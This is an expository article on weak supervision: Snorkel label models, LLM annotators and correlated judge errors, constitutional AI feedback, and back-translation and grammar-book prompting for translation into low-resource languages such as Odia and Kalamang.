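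*Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) describes the software that put the proposal into practice. Experts first write the functions, usually a few dozen. A label model then estimates each function's accuracy without using any correct labels, and combines the functions' outputs into a probability for each example. Finally, an ordinary model such as a neural network trains on those probabilities.

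The last stage matters because the rules cover only some of the data. None of the 33 side-effect functions labelled the sentence "Myasthenia gravis presenting as weakness after magnesium administration". A network trained on their labels still recognised the side effect, presumably because it had learned related wordings from sentences the rules did cover.

*Data Programming* proves that, with a fixed set of labelling functions, the final model's error falls with more unlabelled examples at the same rate as it would with more hand-labelled ones. The proof assumes that the functions' outputs contain all the information an example gives about its correct label, which is true of few real sets of rules.

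### Accuracy without an answer key

Three functions are enough to measure each one's accuracy without right answers, if their errors are independent. Suppose three functions read the written reports in a hospital's archive of head scans and label each scan "bleed" or "no bleed". Their accuracies are 80%, 70% and 60%, but nobody knows these figures. Each function is equally accurate on scans with and without a bleed.

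Write $v_i = +1$ when function $i$ outputs "bleed" and $-1$ when it outputs "no bleed", and let $y$ be the truth on the same scale. The product $v_i y$ is $+1$ when the function is right and $-1$ when it is wrong, so its average is $a_i = 2p_i - 1$, where $p_i$ is the accuracy. For the three functions this gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Since $y^2 = 1$, the truth drops out of the product of two functions' outputs, and independence does the rest:

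$$\mathbb{E}[v_i v_j] = \mathbb{E}[(v_i y)(v_j y)] = a_i a_j$$

The left side depends only on how often two functions agree, which anyone can count.

| Pair of functions | How often they agree | Average of $v_i v_j$ |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 62% | 0.24 |
| First and third | 56% | 0.12 |
| Second and third | 54% | 0.08 |

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, solve these equations directly, three functions at a time:

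$$a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{0.24 \times 0.12}{0.08}} = 0.6, \qquad a_2 = \sqrt{\frac{0.24 \times 0.08}{0.12}} = 0.4, \qquad a_3 = \sqrt{\frac{0.12 \times 0.08}{0.24}} = 0.2$$

These correspond to accuracies of 80%, 70% and 60%, as expected. Accuracies of 20%, 30% and 40% would produce the same agreement, so somebody still has to assume that the functions are better than chance.

Suppose the first function outputs "bleed" for a report and the other two output "no bleed". If bleeds make up half the archive, the evidence for a bleed is $0.8 \times 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.096$ and the evidence against is $0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.084$. The combined label is "bleed" with a probability of 53%, although a majority vote would be "no bleed". With these three functions, the weighted vote always agrees with the first one, so it is right 80% of the time, only slightly more often than the majority vote's 78.8%.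 The probabilities are more useful than this small gain in accuracy. They range from 53% when the first function disagrees with the other two to 93% when all three agree, so the final model can give doubtful reports less weight in training.

The idea is decades older than Snorkel. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate the error rates of individual observers in patient records when the patient's true response isn't available. Their method gives each annotator a full table of error rates, so it can represent someone who misses bleeds but never raises a false alarm. It starts from a guess at the right labels and alternates between two steps. In the first, the probability that the right label is $k$ is

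$$P(y = k \mid z_1, \dots, z_M) \;\propto\; \pi_k \prod_{m=1}^{M} \theta_m(z_m \mid k)$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of class $k$ and $\theta_m(z_m \mid k)$ is how often annotator $m$ gives the label $z_m$ when the right one is $k$. The second step treats these probabilities as if they were counts and re-estimates the shares and error rates from them. The two steps repeat until the numbers settle. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the same procedure for combining the labels of several language models.

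### When the votes are not independent

If the third function is replaced with a copy of the second, the two copies agree on every report, and each agrees with the first function 62% of the time. The same equations now give the copies an accuracy of 100% and the first function, which is actually the most accurate, an accuracy of 62%. The label model will then assign a probability of 100% to the copies' label on every report, and that label will be wrong on 30% of them.

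Even with the true accuracies, a model that assumes the functions are independent can give the wrong answer. If the first function outputs "bleed" and both copies output "no bleed", the model counts the same evidence twice and puts the probability of a bleed at 42%. Counting that evidence once gives the correct probability, 63%. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs a similar reversal with three language models, two of which are alike but not identical.

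Snorkel looks for pairs of functions that agree more than their accuracies can explain, and includes those correlations in the label model. This works if enough of the functions have separate sources of information. But the three functions in the hospital example all read the same reports. If the radiologist missed a small bleed, the report won't mention it, and all three will probably output "no bleed", so comparing their outputs can't reveal the error.

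### How well the rules worked

Ratner, Bach and colleagues compared Snorkel with training on hand labels, using the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's findings that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. On side effects, models trained with Snorkel scored 45.3, against 47.3 with hand labels. On finding married couples in news articles, both methods scored 54.2. In a test close to the hospital example, functions applied to the text of X-ray reports produced labels for a model that was given only the images. The model ranked an abnormal lung X-ray above a normal one about 72% of the time, against 76% with hand labels.

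At a two-day workshop, biomedical researchers wrote rules for labeling text. More than half had never worked on extracting information from text. After a day of teaching and two and a half hours of writing rules, the participants' models had an average F1 score of 30.4. Models trained on seven hours of crowd workers' labels, or about 2,500 labels each, averaged 20.9. The participants' scores ranged from 12.0 to 48.7, so they depended a good deal on who wrote the rules.

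Those results date from before large language models, and later work found that on simple tasks a few dozen trusted labels can cancel the gain. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Than You Think*, attribute this to the simplicity of the tasks. On two harder tasks, sorting bank customers' questions into 77 categories and product reviews into 31, ordinary training needed more than 1,000 trusted labels to match weak supervision. On a third, finding relations between chemicals and proteins, they rewrote the rules with advice from a neuroscience student, and the number of trusted labels needed doubled from about 800 to 1,600. Good rules mattered more than elaborate label models. Of the four label models they compared, a simple majority vote and the Dawid–Skene method did best.

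People still labelled some of the data. The rule writers for the banking and review tasks had about 250 labelled examples to learn from, and the test sets also needed trusted labels.

### Language models as annotators

A labelling function can also be a question to a language model, such as "Does this sentence report a side effect?" The model applies this plain-English rule to each case, so nobody has to program it, and the rule covers inputs that keywords would miss.

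Early comparisons strongly favoured the models. *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which ChatGPT beat crowd workers by about 25 percentage points at a thirtieth of the cost. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) gave annotators a harder task, deciding whether "they" in a Reddit comment meant a group, a specific person or nobody in particular. The best of more than 40 model configurations, Kimi K3, was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 86.2% for the majority vote of the human annotators, who were students and crowd workers. Only one of the 73 people did better than the model. Hartmann left out genuinely ambiguous comments, which probably helped the models, because in earlier research they tended to choose one answer where people recognised that there wasn't one.

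The accuracy of individual labels is an imperfect measure of their value for training. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained on four sets of labels for the same 1,000 sentences from German restaurant reviews, each set produced by a different kind of annotator. In the easier task, the label was a topic and a sentiment, such as "food, positive". In the harder one, annotators also marked the exact phrase that the opinion was about. The table gives the F1 scores of a fine-tuned Llama model.

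| Source of the training labels | Topic and sentiment | With the exact phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 85.6 | 65.5 |
| Students | 85.7 | 69.3 |
| Language model (Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters) | 84.9 | 66.2 |
| Expert | 86.4 | 71.5 |

Who did the labelling hardly mattered on the easy task, but the expert's labels were clearly worth having on the hard one. However, a current frontier model would probably do better than Gemma 3, a fairly small model from 2025.

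The saving over human annotators depends on the model. Donhauser and colleagues paid three crowd workers a total of £0.41 to label each sentence. They estimate that labeling a sentence costs at most a quarter of a US cent with a model run on one's own hardware, but about 36 cents with an expensive commercial model. *Large Language Models as Automatic Annotators and Annotation Adjudicators* (2026) estimates that its system, in which three models label and one settles disagreements, is 15 to 30 times cheaper than the crowd workers.

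Models still trail people on some specialised work. In *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026), human annotators agreed with one another at 0.87, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The large models agreed with them at 0.73 to 0.79. In *Towards Cost-Efficient Video Dataset Construction with Large Language Models* (2026), the best-balanced of four models reached an F1 score of only 0.435. But the two human experts on that task agreed with each other less than one of them agreed with a non-expert, so it's unclear what a perfect score would mean.

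Some apparent model errors are annotator errors. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) rechecked cases where two models disagreed with the human labels and found that the annotators were wrong in 29% of one model's disagreements and 42% of the other's. It did not recheck cases where the model and annotator agreed, and some of those labels may also be wrong.

### Nine models, two opinions

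Asking several models and taking the majority answer looks like the obvious safeguard, and it would work well if their errors were independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how far they are from that. The average correlation $\rho$ between the errors of two models was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into the number of independent votes that $k$ models are worth:

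$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

All nine models were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1% of the total. With independent errors, the expected number was less than one.

The models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shared specific misconceptions. When several of them got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. More accurate models alone may not fix this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models that are more accurate, as well as between models from the same developer.

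Votes from different models can still be valuable when combined with other evidence. *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) used four models to look for mistakes in BIRD, a benchmark that pairs English questions with human-written database queries. Each model wrote its own query, and the system compared the results with those of the official query. It then combined these comparisons with other checks in a label model, which learned which model to trust for which kind of query. On 298 tasks that people had verified, its F1 score for finding errors was 0.92, against 0.89 for a majority vote. *SALUS* estimates that 37% of BIRD's official answers are wrong. An expert revision of the benchmark left 47 of 68 errors that the researchers found by hand uncorrected.

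### From labels to conclusions

In the social sciences, labels are often the data for a statistical test, and a small systematic error can change the conclusion. In a hypothetical study comparing how often two parties' supporters post about the economy, 20% of each side's posts are actually about it. A model finds 90% of those posts on both sides, but it wrongly flags 5% of one side's other posts and 10% of the other's, perhaps because of differences in slang. The labels are 92% accurate overall, yet they put the share of posts about the economy at 22% for one side and 26% for the other. With 5,000 posts from each side, that difference would easily be statistically significant.

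Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 labelling tasks from published studies with 18 models and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the results. Judged against the human labels, about 31% of the conclusions were wrong even with the best models, and half were wrong with small models. More accurate models led to fewer errors, but a result's closeness to the significance threshold predicted errors far better than the model's accuracy did. By choosing among the models and a few paraphrases of the prompt, a dishonest researcher could produce a significant result for 94% of the hypotheses where no effect existed.

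Using as few as 100 human labels alone kept false positives to about 10%, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and model labels without correcting for the model's errors. But a sample that small will miss many real effects, and so will the statistical corrections for model errors. Human labels are therefore most worth paying for when a false positive would be worse than a missed effect.

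### Principles in place of comparisons

The reward models behind chat assistants are trained on a different kind of label, which marks the better of two responses. A language model can supply these labels too. Its prompt contains the user's request, both responses and a written standard, such as an instruction to choose the less harmful one. The probability the model assigns to each option becomes the label. Models often favour a response because of its position, so researchers can ask again with the order reversed and average the results. Training then continues as it would with human choices.

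Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the best-known version in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wrote a short list of principles, called a constitution. A model answered harmful requests, criticised each answer against a randomly chosen principle, and rewrote it. The researchers fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. The model then used the principles to compare pairs of responses, and the researchers trained a reward model on those comparisons. People still judged which responses were more helpful, so the model replaced them only in judging harm.

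Lee and colleagues at Google compared AI feedback with human feedback directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). Human raters preferred summaries from the model trained on AI feedback to those from the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the model trained on human feedback. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63% and 64%. For harmlessness, 88% of responses were rated harmless with AI feedback and 76% with human feedback. The comparison was possible because ordinary raters can judge these tasks, so it provides little evidence about tasks they can't judge. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, whereas AI feedback has low noise and high bias, so using AI feedback instead replaces random errors with systematic ones.

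Anthropic has since given written principles a larger role. In January 2026 it published a new constitution for its model Claude and said that Claude uses the document to produce training data for later versions, including conversations, responses and rankings of responses. The new text is mostly explanation, while the old one was a list of standalone principles. Anthropic's reason for the change was that a model trained on a narrow rule can learn more than the rule's authors intended. For example, a model trained to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't serve the person, might conclude that it cares more about covering itself than about the people it talks to.

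The same approach is spreading to work that only experts can check. In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) use model judges as labelling functions for individual steps of biological reasoning. They warn that a model trained naively on these labels will learn the judges' systematic errors. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) proposes sending experts only the difficult cases and using their feedback to improve the guidance given to the models.

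An hour's work on a rule or principle can improve every label made with it, but a mistake can also affect every label. Bai and colleagues found that some of their over-trained models added the same reassuring phrases to most of their answers to hostile prompts, so they rewrote several principles to discourage overreaction. With human labellers, they would have had to retrain them and collect the comparisons again.

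Someone has to notice a labelling mistake before it can be corrected, and disagreement between people often reveals it. Two of the students who labelled restaurant reviews for Donhauser and colleagues misread the guidelines and marked every topic that a sentence didn't mention as "neutral". Agreement among the students was about 50% in two of the five batches and more than 80% in the others, and the researchers added a warning for the crowd workers. The language model's five runs agreed 97% of the time. If it had misread the same guideline, it would probably have repeated the mistake in all 1,000 sentences, and agreement between its runs would still have been high.

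## What can be done when the outputs do not exist, as in translation for small languages?

A model can learn to translate into a language that has almost no translations if it has a lot of ordinary text in that language and a small number of translated sentences. It learns to write the language from the text, and learns which words go with which meanings from the translated sentences. Without any translated sentences, the same methods have worked mainly for pairs like English and French, which resemble each other, have enormous amounts of text, and have the least need for these methods.

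Translation is the clearest case of missing outputs because the label is a whole sentence. An annotator who guesses between "haemorrhage" and "no haemorrhage" will be right some of the time, and the corrections for noisy labels rely on this. Somebody who doesn't speak a language can't guess a sentence in it, and often nobody is available to check a model's translation.

### Why money does not solve it

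People use about 7,000 languages, but the 200 largest reach 88% of the world's population in a first or second language. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) gives these figures and describes a translation system that Meta built for 1,600 languages. It also explains that translations into smaller languages are hard to buy because few people are fluent in both English and the local language. In many small-language communities, older people speak the local language and the national one. Younger people have moved to the cities, where they use the national language and often English, and they speak the local language less well.

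Meta got better results by commissioning translations from languages such as French, Indonesian, Swahili and Spanish. Suppliers that worked only from English produced worse translations, drove up costs, and failed to deliver a significant part of the work. English also leaves out information that other languages require. A translator given only the sentence "Are you ready?" may need to know whether "you" is one person or several, a man or a woman, a friend or a superior.

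For most small languages, the largest existing source of translated sentence pairs is the Bible, whose numbered verses make it easy to match sentences across languages. Of the 1,561 language varieties in Meta's Bible test, 1,289 had between 1,000 and 40,000 translated sentences from all sources, and 40,000 is roughly a Bible plus one other source. A model trained to write a language from scripture alone will produce old, formal prose and lack the words for most of modern life.

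### Back-translation

Raw text in a single language is much easier to find than translations. Back-translation, which Sennrich and colleagues introduced in 2016, turns this text into training pairs. To train a model to translate from English into Odia, a language of eastern India, it works as follows:

1. Train the model on the available pairs, in both directions.
2. Take a sentence that somebody wrote in Odia, and have the model translate it into English. The English will often be poor.
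3. Train the model to translate in the other direction, with its own English as the input and the original Odia sentence as the desired output.
4. Do the same with real English sentences to improve translation from Odia, and repeat the whole process with the improved model.

Write $m$ for the real Odia sentence and $\hat s$ for the model's English version of it. The loss is the usual one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{back-translation}} = -\log p(m \mid \hat s)$$

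Self-training would instead take a real English sentence $e$, have the model translate it into Odia as $\hat t$, and treat that translation as the label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{self-training}} = -\log p(\hat t \mid e)$$

Back-translation and self-training both pair text written by a person with a machine translation of it. With back-translation, the model learns to produce the Odia that a person wrote, and the machine's mistakes are in the English input, which the model doesn't have to reproduce. With self-training, the model learns to produce Odia that it generated itself, including the mistakes.

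When the output is a real Odia sentence, the Odia is good, but it may not match the English input. Suppose an archive mentions cucumbers in 100 sentences and tomatoes in another 100, and the model translating it into English renders the Odia word for cucumber as "tomato" 30% of the time, at random. Then 130 of the English sentences contain "tomato", and 100 of those, or 77%, are paired with the right Odia word. A model trained on these pairs will learn the right word. If the Odia word for cucumber is translated as "tomato" every time, "tomato" is paired with each Odia word half the time, and "cucumber" never appears in the English, so the model can't learn to translate it from these pairs. Like training on other weak labels, back-translation tolerates random errors much better than errors that repeat.

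Well before large language models, researchers tested how much the output side matters. *Back-Translation Still Matters* (Bathla, Singla and Singla, 2026) describes a 2018 study in which Niu and colleagues trained one model to translate in both directions between English and Tagalog or Swahili, using 24,000 to 51,000 pairs. Removing the training pairs with machine-written outputs improved translation in three of the four directions.

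### Translation without a single pair

Back-translation needs a model that can already translate a little. In 2018, Artetxe et al. and Lample et al. independently showed that a model could learn even this initial ability from unpaired text.

The starting point was a shared representation of the words in both languages. A program can assign each word a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. If each list is treated as a point, "dog" is near "cat" and far from "parliament", and the same holds for the French words. The two languages therefore form clouds of roughly the same shape, so rotating one onto the other gives a crude dictionary without any translations to learn from.

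Word-for-word translation produces garbled sentences, so the model also learned to repair them. The researchers took real sentences, deleted some words, shuffled others, and trained the model to restore the originals. This training, called denoising, needs text in only one language. A model that can restore scrambled French can also turn a word-for-word translation of an English sentence into something closer to correct French.

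The model then translated real French sentences into rough English and learned to recover the original French, and did the same starting from English. As translation in each direction improved, it produced better training inputs for the other.

These methods worked for English with French and German. In 2020, Kim and colleagues tested them on ten translation tasks and found that they did badly when the languages were dissimilar or when the two collections of text came from different domains. In every task, a model trained with 50,000 translated pairs beat the best result obtained without pairs. Marchisio and colleagues found the same year that quality fell quickly when the texts in the two languages differed in subject matter.

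The way the methods start explains each failure. If one language uses a single word where another uses five, the two clouds have different shapes. If the English text is news and the other text is scripture, many words on one side have no counterpart on the other. With little text, most words appear in too few contexts for the program to place them accurately. Small languages often have all three problems.

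Pretrained language models have since replaced the rotated clouds as the starting point, but the difficulty remains. In *Ensemble Self-Training for Unsupervised Machine Translation*, Aharon, Shaki and Kraus (2026) trained small language models on round trips alone and identified two ways the training collapses when the model barely knows one of the languages.

A model trained to translate a sentence and then recover the original can fail in two ways. It can copy its input. If it "translates" an English sentence by repeating it, it only has to repeat it again to recover the original perfectly, so the loss is as low as possible even though the model has learned nothing about translation. It can also produce the same output for every input. That output contains no information about the original sentence, so when translating back, the model learns to ignore its input and write any plausible sentence.

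Aharon and colleagues addressed this by mixing in a small share of random pairs, each matching an English sentence with an unrelated Polish one. These pairs are wrong as translations, but they show the model that the output should be in Polish, which discourages copying. A share between 2% and 10% worked. With too many random pairs, the model learns to ignore the input, and with too few it goes back to copying.

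Even then, the results depended on what the model had learned beforehand. A Llama model with one billion parameters, trained with 100,000 Polish sentences to simulate a language with little data, averaged 17 out of 100 when translating into Polish and 20 into English. A smaller Qwen model that had already learned English and French scored 51 and 53 on that pair. Averaging the predictions of several models, each also trained on a different extra language, raised scores on a measure of character overlap by 1.7 points when translating from English and 0.7 points when translating into English.

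Even perfectly stable training can leave mistakes that round-trip translation doesn't reveal. Suppose the model swaps cucumbers and tomatoes in both directions. Every round trip still returns the original sentence, so only the contexts can reveal the mistake. People slice cucumbers into yoghurt and cook tomatoes into sauce, but for many pairs of words the contexts differ less than that. The data then fit two answers almost equally well, as with the two ministers whom every caption names together, and one translated sentence would show which answer is correct.

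### Odia and Swahili

Bathla and colleagues measured how much a few translated sentence pairs contribute. They trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on 40,000 English sentences, 40,000 sentences of Odia or Swahili, and up to 1,000 translated pairs. They alternated one step of training on the real pairs with four steps of back-translation, then switched the direction of translation.

They compared this with several other uses of the same data, including ordinary fine-tuning on the pairs and continuing the model's pretraining on the raw text before fine-tuning, which is the more common approach with large language models. The table gives scores on XCOMET-XXL, a model that predicts human ratings of translation quality, here on a scale from 0 to 100. The test sentences came from the same kind of text as the training data.

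| Training | Into Odia | From Odia | Into Swahili | From Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1 | 16.8 | 38.8 | 57.6 |
| 1,000 pairs | 42.1 | 45.2 | 42.1 | 60.1 |
| 10,000 pairs | 64.3 | 61.5 | 57.4 | 66.1 |
| More pretraining on raw text, then 1,000 pairs | 58.7 | 57.3 | 46.5 | 67.2 |
| Back-translation, no pairs | 23.1 | 22.4 | – | – |
| Back-translation, 100 pairs | 57.7 | 46.5 | – | – |
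| Back-translation, 1,000 pairs | 66.3 | 54.9 | 62.9 | 62.7 |
| Back-translation with beam search, 1,000 pairs | 72.6 | 63.0 | 67.2 | 68.6 |

In translation into Odia, raw text alone gave 3 points and 1,000 pairs alone gave 22, but the two together gave 46. With back-translation, 100 pairs gave about four-fifths of the improvement that 1,000 gave, and they did better than 1,000 pairs without it.

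Beam search improves the machine-written side of the pairs. The program keeps the five most promising partial translations at every step and returns the best complete one, instead of picking each next word at random according to its probability. In both languages and both directions, a model trained on 1,000 such pairs outscored one trained on 10,000 pairs. Adding similar translated examples to each prompt further raised the score for translation into Odia, to 75.8.

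Self-training failed badly. After three rounds, 99% of the model's translations into Odia contained no Odia script, and most were in English. XCOMET-XXL still gave these outputs between 30 and 42 points, more than the untrained model received, because it doesn't check what language a translation is in. Bathla and colleagues discarded those scores and relied on chrF++, which measures how many characters and words a translation shares with a human one. The self-trained model scored 0.5 out of 100 on chrF++. Self-training can help on tasks where the model's first answers are mostly right, but this model had almost no correct Odia to learn from.

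The quality of the raw text mattered at least as much as its subject. Odia text from the web gave scores from 51.8 to 62.2, compared with 66.3 for text from the same curated collection as the test. The curated text also gave slightly better results on a test drawn from a different collection. Quantity mattered less, since doubling the raw text from 40,000 to 80,000 sentences per language raised the score for translation into Odia by only 1.6 points.

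Some of the gains are less impressive than they sound. Back-translation improved scores for translation into five low-resource languages by 16% to 173% compared with training on 1,000 pairs alone, but the Llama model's score for Amharic rose only from 14.7 to 19.3. Its scores for Odia were also much lower on FLORES-200, a test built from web articles, where the best version got about 49. Three annotators ranked the translations of 110 sentences each into Odia and Sanskrit and preferred the back-translation model to those trained on 1,000 or 10,000 pairs, but a ranking doesn't show whether any of the translations are good enough to use.

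The experiments used models with three billion parameters, tested translation only to and from English, and compared all the methods on two languages, Odia and Swahili. Larger models might make self-training workable, since they would start with better translations. Odia has tens of millions of speakers and Swahili has more, so neither is a small language in the ordinary sense. Although 100 pairs were enough for training, each in-domain test used 2,000 sentences with trusted translations. A community that can produce only a hundred pairs could train such a model but would struggle to measure how well it works.

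### What a few pairs supply

Raw text shows which sentences are normal in a language, and translated sentence pairs show which of them mean the same as a given English sentence. A model trained on a lot of Odia text can recognize a grammatical sentence, but nothing in that text connects the sentence to English. A hundred pairs are enough for the model's first back-translations to preserve some of the meaning. In each later round trip between the languages, the model can use the context of known words to work out unknown ones.

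Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) compared translated sentence pairs with raw text in a small experiment on Kalamang, a Papuan language with fewer than 200 speakers. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, they fine-tuned a translation model on about 1,200 pairs and then added 400 more sentences. When they included the translations of those sentences, the chrF++ score rose from 34.2 to 38.7 into Kalamang and from 28.6 to 36.9 into English. When they used the same material as raw text for back-translation, the score into Kalamang fell to 32.0 and the score into English rose only to 31.6. Four hundred sentences is very little for back-translation, so the comparison favours pairs, but it is a realistic amount for a language like Kalamang.

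### When raw text runs out too

When raw text is scarce, a language model can write more of it. In *TopXGen*, Zebaze, Sagot and Bawden (2025) had Gemma 3, an open model from Google, write paragraphs in ten languages, including Hausa, Igbo and Kinyarwanda, on topics from a list of more than 67,000. Another model translated the sentences into English, which gave about a million sentence pairs. Translating into English is easier than translating from it, and the approach relies on models being better at writing freely in a language than at translating accurately into it.

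Zebaze and colleagues scored the results with a metric that runs from 0 to 25, where lower is better. With a few translated examples in the prompt, a smaller Llama model scored 16.2 for Igbo and 21.1 for Kinyarwanda. Training it on these pairs instead improved the scores to 7.3 and 9.9. Gemma's own translations scored 7.6 and 7.9, so the smaller model roughly matched Gemma in Igbo and fell short in Kinyarwanda. The method transfers one model's ability in a language to another model, so it can't help with a language that no model can write. The outputs are also no longer real text, so the smaller model learns any mistakes that Gemma repeats in Igbo.

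Linguists have documented many languages that have hardly any text online. More than half of the world's languages have both a dictionary and a grammar, according to figures cited by Aycock and colleagues. A language model can take this material as part of its prompt, without further training. Tanzer and colleagues reported in 2024 that models could translate Kalamang when given a grammar book for it. This seemed to show that a machine could learn a language from a description, as a linguist might.

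But a grammar book also contains translated example sentences. Aycock and colleagues split the roughly 500-page Kalamang grammar into examples and explanations, then gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. The table shows the chrF++ scores.

| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Word list | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Grammar explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
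| Example sentences only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Examples, word list and 400 more pairs | 40.7 | 46.6 |
| Whole book, word list and 400 more pairs | 43.7 | 46.1 |

The explanations alone did worse than a plain word list, even though they made up about four-fifths of the book. Adding them to the examples made no real difference when translating into English. For translation into Kalamang, the whole book scored 3.6 points higher than the examples alone, but Aycock and colleagues argue that this isn't evidence that the explanations helped, because they also contain Kalamang words. The share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the prompt predicted the scores well, whichever part of the book the words came from. The gap shrank to 0.7 points when the researchers formatted the examples more clearly and added word-by-word annotations.

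Later work mostly supports them but suggests that the difficulty is in applying the rules. *Reasoning over Grammar* (2026) cites a study in which finding the relevant rule was a bottleneck and complex rules caused further difficulty. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026) used invented formal languages, with a complete grammar in the prompt. Accuracy dropped markedly as the grammar and the sentences got longer. The models often picked the wrong words, invented new ones, or left words untranslated.

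Training can improve this skill. In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) gave a small Qwen model dictionary entries, example sentences and grammar passages for a set of languages, and rewarded it for translations that resembled the human ones. This raised its average score on five languages outside the training set from 18 to 27 out of 100. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same translations lowered the score to 9, apparently because the model learned the training languages rather than how to use the material in the prompt. The experiment doesn't settle the dispute about grammar, since the prompts combined all three kinds of help. It also needed translated sentences for the reward, although they could come from other languages.

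Word lists are also limited because they don't show how the words in a sentence fit together. Thronson, Purushothama and Zeldes (2026), in *Out of Parameters, Saved by Syntax*, give the example "the just judges pen firm drafts". Someone who looked up each word separately might easily arrive at "The firm judges just pen drafts", because most of the words have several meanings. They therefore added a grammatical analysis of each sentence to the prompt, marking the main verb, its subject and so on. This improved translation in five languages beyond what a dictionary achieved, and analyses by people helped more than those by a program.

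Grammar therefore does seem to help when the sentence has already been analyzed grammatically. But this analysis depends on another kind of human label, because the programs that did it had to learn from sentences annotated by linguists, in collections of 6,000 to 60,000 words per language.

These methods are still needed because even the largest models don't know some languages. Thronson and colleagues, writing in November 2026, selected Beja, Chintang, Chukchi and Xibe partly because chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini got the meaning of a test sentence substantially wrong. For Coptic, an ancient language with many surviving texts, the chatbots produced partly usable translations. This was an informal check, and the newest models may do better, but any model, however large, will have little to learn from if a language has almost no text online.

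### Sixteen hundred languages

Meta's Omnilingual MT, released in March 2026, combines most of these methods at very large scale. Its training data include Bible translations in about 1,600 languages, dictionaries for about 1,000, and back-translated text in more than 2,000. For the languages with the fewest translation pairs, back-translation helped most when it made up 10% to 20% of the training data. Better-resourced languages continued to benefit from shares of up to 75%, presumably because the model's back-translations were more accurate for them.

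Linguists also wrote 605 short paragraphs for the project, about 2,200 sentences, in five languages. They designed the paragraphs to cover 61 grammatical functions, such as expressing location, politeness or causing someone to do something. Most languages have some way of expressing each function, so translating the paragraphs should bring out much of a language's grammar, even if the linguists don't know the language. Professional translators then put the paragraphs into 109 languages with few resources, working from whichever of eight widely spoken languages suited them best.

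This small collection had a large effect on a general-purpose model. Alastruey and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with eight billion parameters for five African languages, including Wolof and Yoruba. Its average chrF++ score for translation from English rose from 8.5 to 22.3. Adding two similar collections from earlier work raised it to 28.1. The new data helped less with a model that Meta had already trained for translation, and it slightly lowered that model's score on one test of translation into the five languages.

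The system's coverage differs greatly with the direction of translation. Alastruey and colleagues estimate that when translating into English, it usually conveys the core meaning for 440 of 1,560 languages. Meta's previous system, built for 200 languages, did so for 221. Each system translated only about 130 languages well, so the progress was in making more languages passable.

For translation from English, the earlier and competing systems were close to random beyond 300 to 400 languages, whereas the new system did better than that for about 1,200. Writing a language is harder for a model than reading it. A model that recognises half the words in a sentence can often infer the rest, and its English will be fluent in any case. To write the language, it has to produce the right word in the right form every time.

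The results for the least-documented languages also show how much the system depends on translated sentence pairs. In 53 language varieties with fewer than 1,000 translated sentences, Meta's main Omnilingual model scored 21.6 into English and 12.6 from English on chrF++. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B, which isn't specialised for translation, scored higher, at 24.3 and 13.4. The Omnilingual model was ahead overall, but its advantage came from languages with at least some pairs. The comparison left out the leading commercial models.

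### Who can tell whether a translation is right?

Most of the estimates above come from the Bible, because no other text has been translated into so many languages. The researchers set aside the Gospel of John for testing, but about 30% of its verses closely resemble passages elsewhere in the Bible, and many models were probably trained on all of it. A good score on John is therefore weak evidence that a system can translate a text message or a medicine label.

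Automatic metrics are least reliable where they are most needed. The metrics that Meta tested often failed to detect when a translation was in the wrong language, as XCOMET-XXL did in the Odia experiment. Meta corrected for this by multiplying each score by a separate program's confidence that the language was right. The metrics also gave too little weight to single wrong words that change the meaning. When a system translated a Swedish sentence about cucumbers as one about tomatoes, for example, the metrics penalised it much less than a person would. Meta's new metric had an average correlation of 0.55 with human ratings, where 1 would mean ranking the translations in exactly the same order.

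Human raters compared the new system with the strongest open alternative in 57 translation directions. Three people scored each sentence from 1 to 5, and the new system had the higher average in 44 directions. When translating from better-resourced into less-resourced languages, it averaged 2.99, compared with 1.61 for the alternative. These averages exclude several directions involving very small languages, for which the researchers cancelled the rating after more than 80% of the first batch received the lowest possible score.

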